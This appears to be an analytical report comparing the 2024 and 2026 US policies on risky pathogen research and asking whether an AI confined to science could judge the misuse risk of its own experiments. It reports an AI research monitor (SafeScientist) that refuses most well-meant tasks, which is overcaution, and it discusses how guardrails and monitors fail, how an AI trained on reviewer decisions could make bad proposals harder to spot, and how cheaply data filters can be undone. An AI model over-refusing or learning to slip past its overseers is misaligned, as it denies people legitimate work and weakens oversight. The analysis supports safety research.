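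Checking a name against a list takes no judgement, but the list omits any danger its writers didn't think of. A 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens used traits instead of names, and covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* argues that covid-19 showed this to be too narrow. A virus that spreads easily enough can kill people all over the world and overwhelm hospitals even if fewer than 1% of infections are fatal, whereas Ebola Sudan has killed more than half of known patients.

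The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) used both a list and a description. It defined dual-use research of concern as work that experts can reasonably expect to yield results that "could be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". Only someone with a purpose can misapply a result, so this part of the definition requires a judgement about people.

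Reviewers had to make that judgement only about projects that met two physical conditions. First, the project had to use a listed agent. The list included everything on the federal select agent list, all pathogens in the highest of four risk groups, and most of those in the second-highest, with exceptions such as HIV. Second, the project had to be likely to produce one of nine outcomes, including greater virulence, resistance to treatment and a reduced chance of detection. If a project met both conditions, reviewers considered whether somebody could misapply the results. A system with no human reviewers could have done the screening and passed the remaining proposals to a committee.

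A separate category covered pandemic pathogens without listing them by name. It applied to any pathogen that was "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population" and likely to cause at least moderate disease, if the experiment would make it more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. Reviewers could identify this research without considering misuse, since such a pathogen would be a threat whether its release was accidental or deliberate. The government could still fund work in either category if it decided that the benefits justified the risks.

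### Seven outcomes and their consequences

President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and suspended it elsewhere, according to the University of Maine. Congress was also considering bans. GAO describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would have cut off research grants to institutions that made certain pathogens better at infecting people, spreading or causing disease. Reviewers could have applied that rule almost entirely by assessing the biology of the experiments.

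The replacement came 14 months later. The United States Government calls it a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", which is only half right. It did drop the list of agents. UCLA (2026) tells its researchers that the policy, as issued, applies to all biological agents used in life sciences research, and the definition of an agent is wide enough to include a mould that spoils food. But the policy still has a list of outcomes. Research can count as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these:

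1. making an agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting useful immunity or a vaccine's protection
3. making an agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

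On its own, this list would block much harmless work. A company that made a live vaccine more stable, so that clinics could store it without a refrigerator, might achieve the fourth outcome. A scientist who adapted a human virus to infect mice would achieve the fifth, even if the virus could no longer infect people.

The policy avoids this by adding a consequences test, which research meets only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The harm "could include an information hazard". The policy no longer uses the word "misapplied", but the information hazard clause raises the same question about what readers might do.

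The table shows what a reviewer needs to know to apply the main terms.

| Term in the 2026 policy | What a reviewer needs to know | Could a human-free model apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmissibility, stability, host range | How the agent behaves | Yes |
| Resistance to "useful" treatments | How the agent behaves, and what doctors and farmers use | Yes, if somebody supplies the list of treatments |
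| "Substantial risk" of an outcome | How probable the outcome is, and what counts as substantial | Yes, if somebody supplies the threshold |
| "Seeks" an outcome | What the scientist is trying to do | No |
| A surge in hospital admissions | How the disease spreads, and how many beds there are | Yes, using averages |
| Trade losses or restrictions | How buyers and foreign governments would react | Only from past averages |
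| An information hazard | Who would learn the result, and what they would do with it | No |

The word "seeks" extends the rule only to projects that aim at a dangerous outcome but are unlikely to achieve it, because the rule already covers scientists who have a real chance of achieving one. The information hazard clause matters much more, and its effect depends on how reviewers interpret "could".

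The policy doesn't specify whether reviewers should take the clause literally. Any experiment that makes a pathogen more transmissible produces information that could help somebody do harm. If reviewers take the clause literally, almost every project with a listed outcome will also meet the consequences test. They will then decide nearly every case by the seven outcomes, without having to think about attackers. If they count only information that somebody is reasonably likely to misuse, they will have to estimate readers' aims and skills, as they did before.

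It does partly address who should decide. A new national review board will include specialists in law enforcement and national security, and intelligence agencies will be able to share information with it. But scientists make the first assessment, and their universities' committees need only five members with expertise in the life sciences. The national board reviews the projects that the scientists and committees flag and may audit up to a quarter of the rest. A biologist who has never considered how an attacker might use a result could honestly declare that it has no dangerous consequences.

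A project can also carry a serious information hazard without achieving any of the seven outcomes. For example, a review article might compare published methods and point out the most dangerous one. The policy would not apply because no agent would change, however useful the article was to an attacker. The 2024 categories had the same gap.

### How likely an outcome has to be

Both policies rely on scientists' expectations. Under the United States Government's 2026 definition, research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally "expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results they would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The 2024 policy used the same wording to define "reasonably anticipated".

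This is a sensible test for changes in a virus. It is worded in terms of what experts believe, which a human-free model doesn't represent, but those beliefs matter only as estimates of what the virus will do. A good model of viruses could make its own estimate, though somebody would still have to turn "non-trivial" into a number.

The test works badly for the consequences. On Klotz's figures, a single influenza laboratory has about a 1 in 540 chance of starting a pandemic during a five-year project (5 × 0.00246 × 0.15). A reviewer could fairly call that highly unlikely. In the earlier example of a paper with 10,000 readers, one in a million of them hostile, publication added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack. These chances matter only because so many people would die, and a test of likelihood alone leaves that out. The government presumably wants a lower threshold for consequences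 than for outcomes, since otherwise the policy might not cover the research it was written to stop, but it has not defined one.

It also doesn't define "substantial risk". Federal agencies can't fund research with a substantial risk of a listed outcome that also meets the consequences test. If the research "could potentially" have such an outcome, agencies can fund it after the national board has reviewed it. A scientist who expects a one in ten chance of a more transmissible virus can't tell from the text whether the experiment is banned.

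### Computers and mirror organisms

The policy makes an exception for research done entirely on computers. Scientists may use federal money to develop biological models and software, and to design new forms of biological agents with them, unless an institution or person "of concern" is involved. If they propose to make one of these agents in a laboratory, the policy applies as usual. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will convene a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI, but has not called for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. The 2024 policy also left computational work to voluntary guidance.

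A design on a computer can't infect anybody, so the exemption makes sense as a rule about accidents. But it is hard to reconcile with the information hazard clause, because the design may be exactly what an attacker lacks, and the work poses no accident risk that would give reviewers another reason to stop it.

One practical argument for the exemption is that vaccine designers use similar software, so a ban broad enough to stop every dangerous design would also stop much of their work. Another is that a reviewer can't easily tell in advance which designs would succeed in a laboratory. Still, the exemption is a decision to accept an information hazard, and biology alone can't show whether that decision was right.

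By contrast, a footnote to the first outcome adds that it "includes creation of mirror organisms", which scientists fear mainly because immune systems and predators might fail to stop them. The footnote was necessary because a mirror bacterium would be something new rather than a more harmful version of an existing agent, so a reviewer could reasonably have thought that the list did not cover it.

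The footnote covers only whole organisms, so it doesn't settle the dispute over mirror ribosomes. It also leaves the consequences test in place, so a reviewer who believed that mirror bacteria would starve outside the laboratory could argue that making one was harmless. That argument would probably fail while scientists still disagree, because the test requires only that an experiment "could result in" harm.

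### Who does the research, and where

Other parts of the policy concern people directly. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country "of concern", or research abroad by an institution or person of concern. Reason (2025) gives China as an example of such a country. The ban applies whether or not the research involves one of the seven outcomes, so it would cover a harmless study of soil bacteria. For other countries, agencies have to judge whether local oversight is good enough.

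The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries are responsible for listing the entities of concern and updating the list at least once a year. They have to consider what foreign governments and institutions might do, but a reviewer only has to look up a name. A human-free model could do that too, because the lookup doesn't require understanding why the name is on the list.

Nationality and location are crude evidence of what somebody intends. The likely culprit in the 2001 anthrax attacks worked in an American biodefence laboratory, so a rule based on foreign institutions would not have stopped him. The rule may be better at keeping materials and skills away from governments that the United States distrusts. But it also stops work that could help prevent the next outbreak if that outbreak begins in one of those countries.

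### A cattle virus under both policies

The main change for the influenza experiment at the start of this report is that the 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding it, because the experiment is meant to increase the transmissibility of a virus that could cause a pandemic. Under the 2024 policy, an agency could have funded the experiment after a government panel weighed the risks and benefits.

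The policy still leaves some room for argument, because a footnote instructs reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. Scientists who want to do the influenza experiment have always defended it as a way to prepare vaccines, so they could use the footnote to reopen the question, but they would be unlikely to win given the rest of the policy.

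The two policies differ more over a less obvious case. A hypothetical virus gives cattle a mild cough and doesn't infect people. Farmers worry that it will spread to pigs. A university team proposes an experiment to find out how close the virus is to doing so, and estimates a one in five chance of producing a strain that can infect pigs.

Reviewers applying the 2024 policy would have finished quickly, because the cattle virus fits neither of its two categories. The virus is not on any list, as the first category requires, and it poses no threat of a human pandemic, as the second requires. The U.S. government encouraged scientists to watch for dangers in unlisted agents, but the policy would not have required the team to get federal approval.

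The 2026 policy covers every agent, and a strain that infects pigs has a different host range. A one-in-five chance seems a substantial risk, so the decision depends on the consequences test. The infected pigs might only cough for a week, but foreign governments might stop buying American pork if the strain escaped, and the definition includes trade restrictions. The reviewers would have to predict how cautious those governments would be and consider whether somebody with a grudge against farmers might use the published results.

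If they decide that the consequences could be significant, the team can't have the money. If they are unsure whether the experiment meets the definition, the national board has about 90 days to review it, and the team has to submit a plan for ensuring that no dangerous research takes place. In practice, this probably means changing the experiment so that it can't produce the new strain. The farmers might then never learn how close the virus was to infecting pigs.

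Now suppose the team predicts the necessary changes on a computer and publishes them. The exemption allows this, although the paper might help the person with the grudge more than a strain locked in a freezer would. If the team does the same calculation with an institute in a country of concern, the ban applies again, even though the virus and the prediction haven't changed.

### Objections, reasons and delays

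Most of the published criticism is about this uncertainty. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says that the ways agencies could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The consequences test can be read either way. Several experts had made a similar complaint about the 2025 executive order, calling its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

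Gigi Gronvall, who had argued in 2016 that policy should focus on accidents, told Reardon that the new rules seemed "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. Two years earlier, Gronvall had been "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 policy but warned that its success would depend on how officials interpreted it (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The 2024 policy also required judgement, so vagueness alone probably doesn't explain Gronvall's change of view. A broad interpretation of the earlier rules led to more paperwork, but now it can end a project.

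ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A cautious scientist may therefore give up a useful experiment that reviewers would have allowed. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's Allen Segal argues that the country should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research. Such investment would reduce accident risk, but it wouldn't stop anybody from misusing a published result.

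The United States Government's main reason for a ban is that the benefits of some experiments clearly do not outweigh the risks, so nobody should do them anywhere. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, emphasises that this is the first explicit federal prohibition and promises stronger enforcement and independent assessment of risky projects. The government also says the policy will streamline oversight and isn't meant to impede publication.

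A ban has an advantage over case-by-case review, because scientists and their funders tend to be optimistic about their own work. It is less certain that the new board will be independent, because the funding agencies are responsible for setting it up and it only makes recommendations to them. Reason points out that Congress would have to act to create fully independent oversight outside the department that pays for the research.

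Much of the vagueness could disappear once agencies explain how they will apply the rules. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance. In July, NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements.

NIH had apparently not done so by 16 November, a day before the deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to that date, still listed the policy under future changes and recorded no NIH guidance on it. The list did include NIH guidance from 13 November on buying synthetic DNA, so its editors were keeping up with the agency's notices. Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to finish their own detailed rules.

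NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules, which mainly concern accidents. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft would extend the rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October. A university may soon have to assess the same experiment for leaks under one new policy and for dangerous outcomes under another.

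### What a fixed list loses

Any list of outcomes becomes less accurate as new dangers appear. According to *Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026), the government has rewritten its definition of gain-of-function research six times in 13 years. Some of those changes were corrections. The May 2024 policy, for instance, did not mention mirror organisms, and scientists published their warning about them a few months later. Someone has to keep thinking about microbes and attackers to know when the list needs updating.

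A broader list misses fewer dangers but catches more harmless work. If the cattle virus had turned out to be dangerous, the 2024 agent list would have missed it. The 2026 outcomes cover it, but they also cover many experiments on microbes that nobody would want to steal or use. The consequences test can separate dangerous work from harmless work only if reviewers make the kind of judgement that the list was supposed to replace.

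A list also leaves out what is already public. If a hundred laboratories have published a way to make a certain virus more stable, another such paper gives attackers almost no uplift, although the experiment still carries the usual accident risk. The list treats the first experiment and the hundred-and-first the same way. Under the consequences test, a reviewer could treat them differently, but only by considering what attackers can already find.

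The opposite change, when a new tool makes an old result useful to amateurs, is more dangerous. The 2024 policy allowed for this by basing its definition on "current understanding". The 2026 policy requires scientists to halt a reviewed project if its "context changes" in a way that increases the risk, and the White House will review the policy at least every four years. Both provisions help, but the first applies only to projects still under way, and four years is a long time between reviews when an estimate of AI uplift can go out of date within a year.

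With a list, reviewers can explain a rejection by saying that the virus would infect a new host, which reveals less about how well an attack might work than saying that terrorists would find the experiment useful. Scientists can also predict a decision about host range more easily than one that depends on secret intelligence, and two universities are more likely to agree on it. These advantages are greatest for outcomes that reviewers can check in a laboratory, and mostly disappear once a decision depends on the information hazard clause.

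## What an AI limited to science could judge about its experiments

An AI system with no model of people could check an influenza proposal against a list of outcomes, since that mostly requires predictions about a virus. Its developers would probably want more from it, such as a warning when one of its own proposals is dangerous. How much it could tell them depends on how strictly they exclude knowledge of people from the system. Their reasons for excluding it have little to do with terrorism.

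### Why leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding models of people is that a system without one is easier to check. In *Thoughts on Human Models* they imagine an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. Officials first try it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible. If the system knows about transport but not about officials, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what officials like, the design may look good partly because the system used that model. They compare this to a student who studies past papers for an exam, which makes the mark a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

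Suppose one in ten possible designs is good, and officials approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 5% of the bad ones, two-thirds of the designs they approve are good. If the system's knowledge of officials raises that 5% to 50%, only one-sixth of the approved designs are good, even though the officials are just as careful.

The same reasoning applies to safety reports. An AI's ignorance of people is partly an advantage in judging accident risk, because a committee has more reason to trust an estimate that a virus will stay inside the laboratory if the AI that made it doesn't know what would reassure a committee.

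This protection is incomplete, because engineers who reject a flawed design will adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may be left with designs whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure on a system that models its judges from the start.

They also have doubts about the whole idea, because it isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. People usually rely on the listener to understand people when they explain what they want. Tasks also reveal information about whoever set them. A transport network is for passengers, a request for a vaccine shows that somebody wants to prevent a disease, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer.

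Hubinger's version, STEM AI, adds tools for inspecting the system's internal workings, so developers can check that it is thinking only about science. He notes that this may not be enough, because a system that never considers anything outside its field could still build another system that does. STEM AI also couldn't help make AI safe for people, since its own safety depends on not thinking about them. It might therefore speed up technology, including more powerful AI, without making that technology any safer. It also couldn't help its users work out how somebody might abuse its discoveries, because that too requires thinking about people.

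Garrabrant defended the idea again in a conversation with Rohin Shah, published in 2021. By then his main reason was that researchers might learn to tell, by inspecting a system, whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He was much less hopeful that they could tell whether a system was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. Shah agreed that this would be harder, but was more optimistic that human oversight could manage it.

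Shah also argued that the task largely determines how much a system learns about people. A system that does physics needs to learn little about them, and one that does marketing needs to learn a lot. By that standard, designing a vaccine requires fairly little knowledge of people, but deciding whether to publish the results requires more.

Shah thought STEM AI would be relatively safe if it were only somewhat more capable than humans, because a system that knows nothing about people would struggle to trick them. He was more worried about far more capable versions, which might have goals of their own that gave them a reason to learn about people, and could learn very quickly. Garrabrant accepted that nobody should rely on the approach forever. He wanted researchers to explore it mainly because he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives.

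### What exists in 2026

Some narrow scientific systems already work with almost no information about people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented its biological knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to decide between the hypotheses, and revised its conclusions. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences. In both cases, people chose the field and decided what counted as success.

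The more general systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and plan experiments are built on language models trained on human writing. The leading AI research systems of 2026 have therefore learned about people, and a broad scientific AI without a model of people is still only a proposal.

King argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest". A yeast cell may be hard to understand, but it isn't trying to deceive anybody, unlike an opponent in business or war. That makes yeast easier to predict, but a system trained only on science would be poorly prepared to judge misuse, because its training would have included no opponent who changes plans in response to a defence.

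### What Scientist AI has to know

Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is meant to learn about people without acquiring goals of its own. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said the AI would use the same data as today's leading models, including ordinary human writing.

One job of an AI limited to science would be to act as a guardrail that checks what another AI system proposes to do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the guardrail first considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule. It then estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate the rule under at least one of those meanings, and blocks the action if the probability is above a set limit.

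Suppose the rule is "do not help anyone cause an epidemic" and the proposed action is to publish the influenza paper. On a narrow reading, the rule forbids only instructions for an attack, and the paper has a 0.1% chance of breaking it. On a broad reading, it forbids anything that would make an attack easier, and the chance is 40%. If the limit is 5%, a system using only the narrow reading would allow publication, but the guardrail would block it. The drawback, as with the word "could" in the 2026 American policy, is that a broad enough reading covers nearly all research on pathogens.

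Each step depends on knowledge of people. The guardrail has to account for what a rule's writers might have meant. To predict whether a paper would lead to harm, it has to predict what readers would do with it. Even learning from the scientific literature requires considering why somebody wrote a sentence, since the writer may have been mistaken or lying. The paper says that the system should be able to understand dangerous agents, including deceptive ones, and predict their behaviour. A human-free model has none of this knowledge, so the two proposals are almost opposites, although both aim at a scientific AI that won't manipulate anybody.

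*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact test. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with not answering. This is close to measuring uplift, and it has the advantage of ignoring dangers that would exist anyway.

But, as with uplift, a ratio can be a poor guide to how much danger an answer adds. If an answer may multiply the odds of a disaster by at most three, the system withholds one that raises the chance from one in a billion to four in a billion, but releases one that raises it from 10% to 20%, because that multiplies the odds by only 2.25. A limit of two would stop both answers, along with many others that add practically no danger.

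This paper's safety argument covers harm from hidden goals inside the system. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, and honest mistakes caused by too little data. Both exclusions matter for pathogens. There is very little data about people who want to start epidemics, so an honest system might have to report that it is very unsure.

Scientist AI is also unfinished. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the July paper as a new mathematical framework. That paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but doesn't give a complete method for it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, mentions critics who doubt that the design would be as sound in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

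### A vaccine project

Suppose a health ministry asks a science-only AI to prepare a vaccine against a bird flu that doesn't yet spread between people. The AI has a model of the human immune system but not of what people want. It proposes altering the virus to find out which changes would let it spread, because the answer would show what the vaccine has to protect against. The ministry then asks some questions about the proposal.

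| Question | Can the science-only AI answer? |
|---|---|
| How might the virus get out? | Yes, if somebody supplies failure rates for equipment and staff |
| How bad would an outbreak be? | Yes, using average rates of contact and travel |
| What would it take to repeat the work? | Yes for the steps, materials and machines, but not for how many people have them |
| Would a safer experiment teach nearly as much? | Yes, if "safer" means a lower accident risk |
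| Who would want the virus or the method? | No |
| How much of this is already public? | No |
| Should the team publish? | No |

A science-only AI could not tell what is public, however much it had read, because it would hold its data as facts about nature without recording who knows them. A measurement from a famous journal would look the same as one from the ministry's own freezer. Scientist AI could do better, because it is supposed to keep the source and date of each claim.

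The AI can help a lot with the earlier questions. By Klotz's figures, two years of this work at one laboratory would cause about 17,000 expected deaths from accidents. When the ministry asks for alternatives, the AI produces the following comparison, in which all the usefulness scores are invented.

| Option | Usefulness for the vaccine (out of 10) | Expected deaths from accidents |
|---|---|---|
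| Alter the live virus | 9 | 17,000 |
| Test vaccine designs on parts of the virus that cannot multiply | 6 | Close to 0 |
| Predict the dangerous changes on a computer | 7 | 0 |

The AI recommends the computer prediction, which is more useful than the work on harmless parts and can't infect anybody. A security reviewer might well rank it last, because the result would be a short file that an attacker could copy. In trying to lower the accident risk, the AI has replaced it with a misuse risk that it can't measure.

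This could happen often, because a system that judges safety only by accidents will tend to prefer computer work whenever the results are good enough. As its predictions improve, it will choose computer work more often, and the predictions will become more useful to an attacker.

### Dividing the work

The ministry could let the AI answer the questions about biology and ask people, or a separate system, to answer the ones about readers and attackers. For example, the AI could supply some of the figures for a break-even rate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a similar arrangement, in which the knowledge of narrow systems is limited to their own field of science and a Scientist AI screens the experiments.

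This arrangement assigns each side the work it does best and withholds information about the supervisors from the system that does the science, but it has several weaknesses.

To find the most informative experiment, an AI has to predict what each candidate would show. In the method that Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025, the system learns to do this by choosing a possible experiment, assuming that a particular theory is true and simulating the outcome. If its simulations are good, the ministry's AI may already have worked out how the virus could become more transmissible by the time it asks for permission to do the experiment. Refusing permission would keep the altered virus from being made, but the prediction could still be in the computer's records, even if nobody had looked at it.

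Reviewers could reduce this danger by approving the questions before the AI starts work and by deleting or sealing its intermediate results. However, they would then have to recognise a dangerous question without seeing the answer.

A science-only AI also can't tell which of its findings to withhold. It could send all of them to reviewers, but there might be a great many. Suppose the AI produces 10,000 findings a year, five of them dangerous, and reviewers catch 95% of the dangerous ones. There is a 23% chance that at least one gets past them in a year. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, the chance rises to 92%, even if the reviewers stay just as accurate.

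The ministry could ask the AI to send only findings about transmissibility, resistance to treatment and other listed outcomes. That would cut the number of findings it sends, but the AI would release any dangerous finding that the list left out.

If the developers train the AI on the reviewers' decisions so that it stops proposing experiments they would reject, it will gradually learn what reviewers accept. That is the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out, and it could make a bad proposal harder to spot. The developers could instead give the AI a fixed rule after each refusal, but this would have the usual drawbacks of a list.

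Replacing the human reviewers with a second AI would make the checks faster. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, since otherwise that system might get around it. But a guardrail that understood both the virology and the attackers would combine the knowledge that the division of labour was supposed to keep separate. The dangerous knowledge would still exist if its developers limited what it could do, for instance by letting it output only a probability, but the guardrail would have fewer ways to use it.

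*AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing Scientist AI's assessments with varied and partially independent controls. A second check helps much more when its errors are independent of the first's. If two checks each miss 5% of dangerous findings for unrelated reasons, only one in 400 gets past both. But the second check may add almost nothing if both rely on similar language models that miss the same findings.

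### Telling unintended harm from malice

SafeScientist (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a working AI research system with checks of this kind. It takes a request, discusses ideas among several AI agents, uses simulated laboratory tools and writes a paper. Separate monitors watch the request, the discussion and the tools, and an ethics reviewer checks the paper. The system relies on language models throughout, so it is not human-free.

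To test it, the researchers wrote 240 risky tasks in six fields, divided equally between four sources of risk:

- The user openly wants to do harm.
- The user wants to do harm but hides it behind academic or fictional language.
- The user means well, but the work could have harmful consequences.
- The task is harmless in itself, but carrying it out is hazardous.

A science-only AI could in principle recognise much of the danger in the last two groups from the task alone, but the danger in the first two depends on what the user wants. Hidden malice is especially hard to detect because a doctor and an attacker could ask the same question about a resistant virus.

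The monitor that screens requests refused 208 of the 240 tasks, or about 87%. Half of the tasks involved no bad intent, so even if the monitor refused all 120 malicious ones, it must also have refused at least 88 of the other 120. The test set distinguishes unintended harm from malice, but the monitor refused most tasks of both kinds. It does have a "warning" label for research that is risky but still worth doing, and some of the well-meant tasks may have deserved refusal. Even so, a monitor that refuses nearly three-quarters of well-meant but hazardous research would be of little use to a vaccine laboratory.

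The headline safety score has a related problem, because the researchers gave every refusal a perfect score. On 20 biology tasks, the full system averaged 4.83 out of 5 for safety, compared with 2.45 for two ordinary AI research systems, but it refused 18 of the tasks. The two papers it did write must have averaged about 3.3. Without the request monitor, the system refused nothing and also averaged 3.3. The other safeguards therefore seem to have made the papers somewhat safer, while the rest of the improvement came from refusing to write them.

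The results for the tool monitor are more encouraging. In 120 simulated tasks, the system used laboratory tools safely 43% of the time when its instructions were honest, but only 6% of the time when a malicious instructor tried to trick it into dangerous practices. With the monitor on, these figures rose to 50% and 48%. The instructor's intentions then made almost no difference, apparently because the monitor compared what the system was about to do with each tool's safety guidelines, and an action such as overheating a reactor is dangerous whoever asks for it.

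A science-only AI could carry out checks like that, and they would protect against a saboteur as well as a careless user. But even with the monitor, about half of the tool use was unsafe. The checks also cover only harm in the laboratory, so they would not catch someone who followed every safety guideline and planned to misuse the results later.

### Removing dangerous data first

Developers can also try to limit misuse before a model exists by removing information about dangerous pathogens from its training data. The developers of the biological model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open, another biological model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

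A filter of this kind depends on a judgement about people that its developers made in advance. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested several versions, from one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives to one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Biology can show which viruses belong in each group, but the choice of which group to remove depends on what somebody might do with the model and how much legitimate virology research the developers are willing to give up. Once they have decided, the filter can make the model safer even if the model has no concept of an attacker.

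The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of different sizes with and without the filters. These models learn patterns in proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of changes to a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the unfiltered ones improved on both viral and other proteins. Models trained without viral proteins improved almost exactly as much on other proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

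On average, the filter worked as intended, and it worked better on larger models. But most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The filter made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza, so a developer who removed viral data because of the influenza controversy could easily have overestimated the protection.

The filter was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, provided that somebody already had the model, the data and the skill to retrain it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing a similar filter on a language model would cost less than $100. Filtering therefore offers little protection once anyone can download a model, though it may do more if the developer keeps control of it.

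For the health ministry, the filter has a more basic problem, because the vaccine project needs a model that is good at virology. Another technique confines the dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, which developers can then remove. They can keep a complete version for trusted users and give everybody else the reduced one. This would suit the ministry, but somebody would have to decide whom to trust, which the filter had seemed to make unnecessary.

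These results also suggest that deleting texts about people might not stop a model from learning about them. The filtered models still learned a fair amount about viral proteins from other proteins, because all proteins obey the same chemistry. However, scientific data may contain fewer clues about people than other proteins contain about viruses.

### The cost of teaching it about malice

Developers could avoid some of these problems by teaching the scientific AI about attackers. It could then notice that the computer prediction was more dangerous than it looked, and might choose the work on harmless parts of the virus without waiting for a reviewer. It could flag the few findings that needed attention. It might also become suspicious of a user who asked for a resistant virus but showed no interest in treating anyone.

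The same knowledge would also help an attacker. To decide which findings to hide, the AI would have to rank them by how useful they would be to an attacker, and the ranking itself would be useful to one. A science-only AI could give a malicious user the biology, but it couldn't advise on which result would frighten people most or how to deceive a supplier. Developers would also lose the advantage that Garrabrant valued most. They can treat any sign of reasoning about deception as a reason to stop a system that isn't supposed to think about people, but such signs would be normal in a system that has to reason about attackers.

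The benefit is also limited because the AI would inherit the experts' disagreements about attackers. It would probably be better at recognising an openly malicious request than at estimating how many readers of a paper would want to start an epidemic.

Limiting an AI to science seems reasonable in fields where accidents are the main danger. An AI that designs batteries or stronger alloys can do most of its own safety assessment, and occasional human review should catch most of the rest. Work on dangerous pathogens is different because a single finding could do enormous harm and can't be taken back once it has spread. A science-only AI shouldn't choose its own questions in that field. People would have to approve each line of work before the AI began predicting results, and keep the results from spreading until somebody who understood attackers had seen them. This would make the AI much slower,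 and a government might reasonably prefer a guardrail with knowledge of people, provided it was separate from the system doing the science.

Such a guardrail would also depend on who controlled it. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio thinks even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero is pairing its research with a high-profile board. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise says that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse and calls for laws and international treaties. If a later government wanted the bird flu as a weapon, it could switch off the guardrail and keep the scientific AI, which could not detect that the project's purpose had changed.
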